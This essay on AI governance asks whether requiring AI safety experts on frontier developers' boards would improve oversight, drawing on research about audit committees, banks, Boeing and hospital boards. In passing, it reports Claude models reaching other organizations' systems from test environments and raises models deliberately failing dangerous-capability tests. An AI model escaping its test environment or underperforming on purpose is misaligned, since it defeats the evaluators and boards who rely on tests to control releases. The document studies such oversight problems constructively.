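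Even a real expert can make the rest of the board less careful. Directors who feel they don't understand a subject tend to accept the opinion of a colleague who seems to, and may stop studying it themselves. Several interviewees raised this problem without prompting, usually about cybersecurity. Financial experts can have the same effect. Enron's board had many financially sophisticated members, and one management professor thought this had encouraged the other directors to defer to them.

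Shapira and Nili have no data on whether companies with a designated expert made worse decisions, so deference to the expert is a plausible but unmeasured risk. The interviews in *Inexpert Supervision* suggest that having no expert may be no better, because directors without an expert colleague deferred to the security officer whose work they were supposed to check.

### Banks whose directors understood the risks

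The 2008 financial crisis let researchers test whether directors who understand a risk want less of it. The best-known study, published by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson in 2014, found that US banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the crisis, as measured from both balance sheets and share prices. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

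The experts probably understood what the banks were doing. But directors answer to shareholders, and a bank's shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes depositors $92 million. The other $8 million belongs to shareholders. The bank can either make safe loans that are certain to earn $2 million, or buy securities that have a 90% chance of earning $4 million and a 10% chance of losing $30 million. Shareholders can't lose more than their $8 million, so depositors or the government's deposit insurance would have to cover the other $22 million of a $30 million loss.

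| Average outcome | Safe loans | Risky securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$2.0 million | +$2.8 million |
| Depositors or deposit insurance | 0 | −$2.2 million |
| Everyone together | +$2.0 million | +$0.6 million |

Shareholders' expected gain from the risky securities is 0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $8 million, or $2.8 million. A director with no financial training might refuse the securities because they look complicated. An expert would see that they are the better choice for shareholders and might help management buy more.

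The experts may not have caused the banks to take more risk, since banks that already wanted to do so may have recruited directors who understood complex securities. In either case, the experts did not restrain the banks' risk-taking.

In Germany, by contrast, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum found that banks with less competent boards tended to lose more in the crisis. They studied the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks, and directors of state-owned banks had much less financial experience than those of private banks. Some of the state banks' directors were politicians, so the comparison was partly between people who knew banking and people who knew very little about it. Expertise may prevent losses caused by ignorance but not those caused by deliberate bets.

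Staff whose job was to limit risk seem to have helped more reliably. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how senior the chief risk officer was and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis were less exposed to extreme losses and did better during it. The score included whether the risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, so expertise was part of a system that also gave someone the authority to object.

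The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large listed bank holding companies to have a risk committee with at least one risk management expert. René Stulz and colleagues found in 2021 that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this does not mean the committees failed, because a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk its shareholders want. But the result is discouraging for regulators who hoped the committees would make banks safer.

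### Boeing after the settlement

Boeing is the clearest case of a company that had to add safety expertise to its board. Two crashes of its 737 Max airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Pension funds that owned Boeing shares then sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware court heard that no board committee had been directly responsible for airplane safety before the crashes, and it let the case proceed in September 2021.

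The directors settled soon afterward for $237 million, by far the largest sum in a case of this kind. Boeing also agreed to appoint a new director with expertise in airplane safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. Shapira and Nili believe it was the first such settlement to focus on what directors know. Earlier ones had usually required more independent directors.

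In June 2022 Boeing elected David Gitlin to its board. He was the chief executive of the air-conditioning company Carrier and had previously run a large aerospace supplier. The board already had an aerospace safety committee, which dated from 2019. By the standards of most expertise rules, Boeing now had both the experts and a committee for them to serve on.

A door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 on January 5, 2024, minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it the previous September so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it again without the bolts. There was no record of the panel's removal, so no inspector knew to check it.

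The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. They also criticized the aviation regulator for not dealing with repeated problems in how Boeing handled the removal of parts. A director who knew aircraft production could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, though no director could have spotted the four missing bolts.

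The public doesn't know whether anyone on the board did ask, and we can't tell from one company what would have happened without the new directors. Many of the factory's problems were older than the settlement, and a board needs years to change how thousands of people work. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the regulator reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently. If the managers' view was too rosy, their reports to the board probably were too.

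The settlement's wording was also so broad that someone who had run an airline's finances could claim aviation experience, much as a chief executive who has supervised a finance chief can qualify as a financial expert. Even so, Shapira and Nili consider Boeing a good candidate for specialist directors, because safety is central to its business and the board will need their expertise at almost every meeting. A software company's board would need a climate change expert much less often.

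### Doctors on hospital boards

The best evidence that experts can improve physical safety comes from English hospitals. Gianluca Veronesi, Ian Kirkpatrick and Francesco Vallascas studied hospital trusts in the National Health Service from 2006 to 2009. Trusts with a larger share of clinicians on the board had higher quality ratings, and the link was strongest for doctors. These trusts also had lower morbidity, a measure of illness among patients. The evidence for adding nurses and other health professionals was much weaker.

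Good hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors to their boards. The researchers tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their result, but such tests can't entirely rule it out.

The boards in this study are unlike those of American companies. They include senior executives as well as outside directors, and the law requires at least one of the executives to be a doctor and another to be a nurse. The study therefore compares boards that have the minimum number of clinicians with boards that have more, and it can't measure the effect of adding the first clinician. Many of the clinicians also worked at the hospital they helped to govern. They were not independent, but they knew which wards were short of staff without waiting for a report.

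Hospitals can also compare themselves with one another, since they treat similar patients and record what happens to them. Directors don't always use these comparisons. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of US nonprofit hospitals for a study published in 2010. Among hospitals with poor scores for quality of care, no chair said that their hospital performed worse than the typical American hospital, and 58% said it performed better.

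### What else lands on the audit committee

Many boards have given new risks to the audit committee instead of setting up a new committee. Cybersecurity and AI governance are now regularly on its agenda, according to *The Expanding Role of the Audit Committee Chair*, a report by the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates. Eric Brandt, who chairs several audit committees, says they take on "anything that doesn't have a clear home".

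Extra work could make a committee worse at its original job. *The scope of audit committee oversight and financial reporting reliability* tests this using audit committee charters from 2000 to 2006, which list each committee's duties. The researchers measured each committee's workload by the number of words in its charter. Directors they interviewed said their committees performed every duty listed.

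Companies with longer charters were less likely to restate their accounts, and the link was strongest for the longest charters. A heavy workload helped most when the committee's members were capable and met often, and it did not seem to be a problem in itself.

The kind of duty mattered more than the amount. Restatements were rarer when more of the charter concerned internal controls, but more common when more of it concerned financial risk management, such as overseeing how the company hedges against price changes. Companies also paid their auditors less when the committee had more risk management duties, which suggests that it was demanding less auditing. The NYSE began requiring audit committees to review financial risk management in 2004, which may have made their main job harder.

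Another explanation is that companies that hedge a lot have more complicated accounts, which are easier to get wrong. The researchers reweighted their sample to make the companies more alike, but only on characteristics they had measured. They also counted words, not the hours committees spent on hedging. A committee may have several paragraphs about hedging in its charter but spend only ten minutes a year on it.

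The data end before cybersecurity became a common duty for audit committees, but the finding is a reason for caution about adding it to their work. A retired auditor who is good at questioning reserves may be little help on network security, and the committee would have less time for the accounts.

### Directors with AI backgrounds

Research on directors who understand AI has so far mostly measured business results. In 2025, MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity (profit as a percentage of what shareholders have invested) about 11 percentage points higher than their peers. The boards may not have caused the difference, because very profitable companies can more easily recruit the directors they want.

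Profit also isn't a measure of safety. A director who knows AI well might help a company sell more of it or release a product sooner, which would raise the return on equity. The result from the banks suggests this is a real possibility.

The available data also make it hard to isolate directors who know about AI, let alone AI safety. Shapira and Nili, for example, put expertise in technology, cybersecurity and AI in a single category. According to the article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, boards that do discuss AI tend to ignore its security. No published study appears to have tested whether companies with AI experts on the board have fewer dangerous failures in the AI systems they build or use.

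## What does this evidence predict for AI safety experts on developers' boards?

An AI safety expert would probably improve the board's understanding of safety more than the developer's behavior. No study has measured either effect, so any prediction has to start from the research on financial experts and adjust for the differences between the two jobs. Most of those differences mean that a lone expert would have less support, and that a board without one would have almost nobody else to rely on. Whether her knowledge changed decisions would depend mainly on whether the board could overrule the chief executive.

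### How the two jobs differ

The manufacturer's audit committee had to notice that a reserve had fallen from $5 million to $3 million. Suppose a developer's safety committee receives a one-page summary of tests on a new model. The model completed 4% of a set of hacking tasks, the company's limit is 20%, and the staff recommend releasing it. A director who has never tested a model would see a comfortable margin, but an expert would ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, whether it might have failed on purpose, and whether the company will release the same version it tested. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a problem with any of the three can make a test misleading.

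Accounting experts seem to help because they know which files to ask for, and AI experts would probably have the same advantage. The two fields are less similar in what happens after the expert asks.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so an AI expert can't settle an argument by citing a published standard, as a retired controller often can. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, go further and describe the science of evaluating AI as immature. The companies' own limits are also too vague to settle the argument. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because their policies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". This makes an expert less useful in a dispute, since a chief executive can answer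 her judgment with his own. She could partly solve this problem by getting the company to write down its limits before the test results arrive.

A US oversight board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work, but AI evaluators have no such overseer. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess a developer or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose.

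AI evaluators are not licensed as auditors are, which makes an expert on the board more useful. When nobody has vetted the evaluator, someone on the committee has to notice if the evaluation's scope is too narrow. The audit research offers some support for this, since a few of the benefits of accounting expertise were larger at companies with smaller audit firms. AI evaluators are mostly young organizations with far less money than the developers they assess. An expert would add less if lawmakers set up a licensing system for evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment.

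Failure is harder to see in AI than in accounting. A misstatement has a size in dollars, and a restatement corrects it in public. When Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, no rule settled whether those incidents were material. Brundage and colleagues note that the field hasn't even agreed on how large a change to a model should trigger a new assessment. The worst failures that people fear have not happened, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is preventing them. This makes an expert less useful, because executives risk less by ignoring a warning that nobody may ever prove right. But an expert can recognize a near miss. She would want to know why a model escaped even if it did no damage, when other directors might only feel relieved.

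The law also gives her less support than it gives a financial expert. Investors can sue over false accounts, and the SEC can take action. The accord has no penalties, and California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, in *Board Oversight of AI*, a memo from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, explain that Delaware law "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A board that accepted the one-page summary would probably be safe from liability. Weak liability makes an expert less useful because her colleagues risk little by outvoting her, although they might find it harder to claim good faith later if the minutes record her warning.

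Boards can also find financial experts much more easily than AI safety experts. Financial executives make up 34% of this year's first-time directors at S&P 500 companies, according to Spencer Stuart (2026), an executive search firm. Only 2.7% of directors in the index disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021, according to Conference Board figures in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), and fewer still would know about AI safety. This scarcity lowers the likely benefit of requiring AI safety experts, because a board that can't find a good candidate will settle for a weak one.

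Finally, AI changes much faster than accounting. An AI researcher who retired ten years ago has never tested anything like a current model, while a controller's knowledge of reserves would still apply after that long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This makes an up-to-date expert more useful, since the other directors can't catch up by reading. But having an expert who has fallen behind could be worse than having none if the other directors still trust her.

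A board member who understands the evidence is more valuable because AI evaluators are unlicensed and the field changes quickly. But missing standards, hidden failures and weak liability make that member easier to ignore. Adding an expert should therefore affect the board's understanding more than its decisions.

### Which AI background corresponds to which financial one

The accounting research found that the kind of expert a company has matters a great deal. AI experts' backgrounds differ at least as much as those of financial experts. The counterparts below are inferences from the tasks people have done, since nobody has compared these groups on boards.

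| AI background | Closest financial counterpart | Would probably notice | Might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities and alignment | Former outside auditor | A weak or badly designed test | A badly managed team |
| Building models | Former controller | Shortcuts in training, changes made since the test | Reasons to slow down |
| Computer security | Former internal auditor | An open internet connection, poor protection against theft | A model that misuses access it is supposed to have |
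| Safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power | Finance expert, such as a banker | Ignored near misses, missing records | Flaws peculiar to AI tests |
| Running a technology company | Supervisory expert | A safety team without enough staff or authority | Most technical flaws |

If accounting experts are useful because they have experience of the task, people who have tested models should make the best safety experts. People who build models know as much about how they work, but the expert directors who went along with their banks' risks before 2008 suggest that such knowledge isn't enough for good oversight. A model builder who owns shares in a developer, or who has spent a career trying to make models more capable, could also go along with the developer's risks.

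Safety engineers would be useful alongside an AI specialist, much as finance experts complemented accounting experts. Someone from an aircraft factory would recognize that the forgotten internet connection in the hacking test was the same kind of failure as Boeing's missing bolts. In both cases, someone opened something and no record led anyone to check that it was closed properly.

Technology executives have the weakest claim to be experts, but they may still be worth having. Supervisory experts did well at getting management weaknesses fixed, and directors with high standing seemed better able to confront executives. The committee probably needs someone who can recognize a worthless test and someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and these may be different people.

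### A definition of an AI safety expert

The word "technology" is already too loose to help. Almost half of new S&P 500 directors have technology experience, and Business Chief (2026) points out that the label covers both a retired telecoms chief and a specialist in AI governance. A rule would need something closer to the SEC's first draft for financial experts, which required hands-on work, than to its final version. For example, it could define an AI safety expert as a director who meets all three of these conditions:

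1. Within the past five years, the director has personally done, or made the technical decisions in, work that tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or unintended behavior, or that designed or tested safeguards for such models.
2. The director can judge from the underlying evidence, without relying on a summary, whether it supports the company's claims about a model's safety.
3. The director understands how the company trains and uses its models well enough to see what its tests leave out.

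Neither supervising people who do AI safety work nor building or selling AI products would by itself qualify a director as an expert. The company would have to publish the work that qualified the director. Independence would be a separate test, because an expert can still be too close to the company.

| Candidate | Would qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Researches ways to bypass models' safeguards |
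| Paul Christiano | Yes | Has worked on alignment and on testing models for the government |
| Paul Nakasone | Not on his security career alone | Would need recent work on AI models themselves |
| Dario Amodei | Perhaps | Depends on how far he still makes technical decisions; he would fail the independence test at Anthropic |
| John Hennessy | No | His technical work was on processors |
| Mark Zuckerberg | No | Employs people who do the work |
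| An aviation safety engineer | No | Could qualify after working on AI safeguards |
| A former evaluator at a government AI institute | Yes, if recent | Has done the task the committee oversees |

Companies would stretch the phrase "made the technical decisions" the most, just as they used "actively supervising" to qualify chief executives as financial experts. Publishing the work that qualifies each director should limit this. Shapira and Nili could cast doubt on so many cybersecurity labels only because the companies had printed the directors' biographies in the same document.

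The five-year limit also has a drawback. It would exclude some experienced people, and a director who stopped doing technical work on joining the board would eventually lose the title. But without a limit, the definition would include people whose knowledge was out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they expect many to hire subcontractors because few organizations have all of it. A single director won't have all of it either, so the definition requires the part that a committee would find hardest to replace, the ability to tell good evidence about a model from bad.

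### Why understanding is only one of three steps

Consider a board that prevents a dangerous release only if it is informed of the problem, understands it and can act on it. In the hacking test, someone has to tell the committee that the model had internet access, the directors have to see why that matters, and they need the power to delay the release. If the steps multiply, then:

chance that oversight succeeds = chance informed × chance it understands × chance it can act

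The following chances are hypothetical. They are not estimates for any real company.

| | Informed | Understands | Can act | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak board | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Weak board with an expert | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Powerful board without an expert | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Powerful board with an expert | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% |

The expert makes the same proportional difference at both boards, since 0.8 is about 2.7 times 0.3, but she adds only 5 percentage points at the weak board and 20 at the powerful one. In this example, power without expertise also does more good than expertise without power. That result depends on the chosen numbers, which give power the larger proportional increase.

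Multiplying is valid if each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table also assumes that adding an expert changes only the board's understanding, which is probably not quite true. She might ask for reports that nobody had thought to send. If that raised the chance of being informed from 0.5 to 0.6, the weak board's chance of success would be 9.6% instead of 8%. A hostile chief executive might respond by telling the board less. If the chance of being informed fell to 0.3, the chance of success would fall to 4.8%, cancelling most of her benefit. The formula also leaves out deterrence, where executives fix a problem because they know she will ask about it.

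Averages can also hide differences in how much an expert would help each developer. Suppose one developer has a 0.8 chance of informing its board and a 0.35 chance that the board can act, while another has chances of 0.2 and 0.05. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the same as the weak board's. Raising the chance that the board understands from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the chance that it is informed, understands and can act from 8.4% to 22.4% at the better-run developer, but only from 0.3% to 0.8% at the worse-run one. In this example, an expert is a poor remedy for bad governance. Lisic and colleagues found much the same pattern in audit committees under powerful chief executives.

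### What each rule would probably do

The percentages below are rough judgments of the chance that, within three years, a rule would lead a developer without an AI safety expert on its board to delay a release or add an important safeguard when it otherwise would not have. They assume the narrow definition above and draw on research on accounting, banks and other fields, since there are no direct data.

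| Rule | Independent board | Founder control | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose an expert or explain why there is none | 15% | 5% | Moderate to high |
| At least one expert on an independent committee | 40% | 15% | Moderate |
| Experts chair the committee or form its majority | 55% | 25% | Low |

A disclosure rule would probably lead companies to name an expert quickly. This prediction deserves the most confidence because it has the closest precedents. Ld concluded that companies appointed financial experts mainly to comply with section 407, and most of the newly labeled cybersecurity experts were already on their companies' boards. A strict definition would make such relabeling harder, but a company could still explain that it had no expert instead of appointing one. At a founder-controlled company, the embarrassment would fall on someone who can't lose a shareholder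 vote. The rule might do slight harm if customers or officials took the naming of an expert as evidence that the models were safe.

Requiring one expert on an independent committee should do more, because the committee would then have a member who can question the staff and the evaluator. The estimate is still below 50% because adding a financial expert seems to have helped less than simple comparisons between companies suggested, especially when companies recruited the expert after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If a founder controls the company, the founder would also influence who got the seat. An order like the one that protects members of Meta's privacy committee from easy removal might move the estimate for a founder-controlled company part of the way toward the estimate for a company with an independent board.

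An expert-led committee would probably have the largest effect, but no rule for audit committees has required anything like it. Some of the accounting evidence is encouraging, since companies that had to restate their accounts did so faster when an accounting expert chaired the committee. But deterring fraud seemed to depend on the whole committee's standing, not just the chair's. A committee made up mostly of little-known researchers could therefore understand every test and still fail to persuade management. At a founder-controlled company, their main leverage might be resigning publicly.

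Real developers don't fit neatly into either column. Anthropic falls between them because it has both a trust and founders with a controlling vote. OpenAI already has experts on its safety committee, so a one-expert rule would mainly affect Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Because founders hold so much voting power at these companies, the rule's average effect would probably be closer to the founder-control estimate than to the one for independent boards.

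The order of the estimates is more reliable than the numbers. There is about an 80% chance that any of these rules would do more under an independent board than under founder control, because several studies of chief executive power point in that direction. The chance that an expert-led committee would do more than one with a single expert is perhaps 65%. An expert could also change a decision for the worse by holding back a safe model, and outsiders would find that mistake as hard to recognize as a dangerous release.

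### Objections to expert directors

Most of the published criticism concerns companies in general, for which AI is one risk among many. Gesser and colleagues argue that AI is fundamental enough to require an AI expert on the board at only a very small percentage of companies. Frontier developers clearly belong to that group, so this part of the argument comes close to supporting a narrow rule.

The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of directors and officers, objects that specialists take seats from people who know the industry and how to run a business. It notes that commentators have also called for specialists in cybersecurity, environmental issues, supply chains and geopolitics over the years. A retailer that appointed all of them would have few seats left for people who knew retailing. The objection is persuasive for most companies, many of which have barely begun to oversee AI. *Emerging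 Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) describes a review in which only 245 of more than 3,000 US companies disclosed any board-level oversight of it. But the objection is weaker for an AI developer, where knowing how models fail is part of knowing the industry. SpaceX is a harder case because its board also has to oversee rockets.

Others want boards to change faster. A National Association of Corporate Directors commission concluded that overseeing technology may require replacing some directors, and its co-chair said boards should be "aggressive" in reviewing their membership, Bloomberg Law reported.

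Without a requirement, boards may not choose the experts they say they need. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet 81% said a candidate's fit with the board's culture was very important, compared with 27% for specialized expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Among those who wanted at least one colleague replaced, only 36% said the board considered skill gaps when planning for new directors. AI developers' boards may value AI knowledge more than these boards do. But boards that prefer people who fit in are unlikely to appoint many directors as blunt as Christiano.

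#### Too few candidates without ties

Gesser and colleagues warn that few people with deep AI expertise are also qualified to be public company directors, and that those who are may own stakes in AI companies. This conflict of interest is worse for frontier AI, because many of the leading experts hold shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of these experts from audits would leave too few auditors. Former employees of private developers may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

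However, there are few seats to fill. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers, so one expert for each would take twelve people, and a three-person majority of experts on every committee would take 36. Universities are an obvious place to find them. Brundage and colleagues regard academic researchers as a large source of potential auditors, and Kolter, a professor, chairs a safety committee.

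A rule would need its own test of independence, because the NYSE's test doesn't disqualify someone for owning a lot of the company's stock. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's leader should not directly own shares in the developer, while recent employees could help with narrow technical tasks. A similar rule for directors could keep shareholders out of the expert's seat and still let the committee consult them. It would exclude some of the best-informed candidates, but experts who stand to make a lot of money from the next release are poorly placed to decide whether to delay it.

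#### Deference by the other directors

Gesser and colleagues also warn that the other directors may defer too much to an AI expert and lose the incentive to learn about AI themselves. Shapira and Nili's interviewees had similar fears about cybersecurity experts.

But directors without an expert defer too, as they did to security officers in *Inexpert Supervision*. At a developer, they would probably defer to the chief executive or the staff who want to release the model, and deferring to an independent director seems better. Two experts with different backgrounds would be better still, because they could disagree in front of the other directors, and the committee would be less likely to share one expert's blind spots.

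#### Advisers or training instead

Outside advisers are the most serious alternative to an expert director. They can be up to date, they don't need boardroom experience, and a committee can hire a biologist for one model and a security specialist for the next. If good advice raised the weak board's chance of understanding from 0.3 to 0.6, its chance of success would double from 3% to 6%, compared with 8% with an expert.

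An adviser has no vote, though, and attends only when invited. Management may also choose the adviser and decide what to ask. Delaware's protection for directors who rely on advice makes it safer to hire advisers, but it doesn't help directors tell good advice from bad. Advisers would be a much closer substitute for an expert director if the committee hired them and they reported to it alone. Even then, someone has to notice when the advice avoids a hard question, which is easier for a director who has done AI safety work.

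Training directors is a weaker substitute for expertise. Gesser and colleagues think every director should have basic AI literacy. A few days of training could teach directors what a dangerous-capability test is, but it won't enable a former retail executive to find a flaw in one. It may mainly help the other directors follow the expert's argument, so that they defer to her less.

#### Too few developers for a statistical test

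If regulators did require experts, researchers would struggle to tell whether the rule worked. Suppose six of the twelve developers had an AI safety expert on the board and six did not. If none of the six with experts had a serious failure and four of the others did, the p-value would be about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. At least five of the six without experts would have to fail for the difference to be statistically significant. Even the 26 companies that added a financial expert were too few to give a clear answer, and restatements are far more common than AI disasters.

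There are few developers to study, which is a reason to collect other kinds of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents after models are in use. Its reports could show whether developers with experts on their boards fix problems sooner or repeat them less often. Researchers could also set up dozens of practice boards, put an AI safety expert on a randomly chosen half, give every board the same flawed test report, and compare how many in each half find the flaw. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem, but the experiment would measure only whether boards understand the report, not whether they can act on it, because a practice board has no founder who can outvote it.
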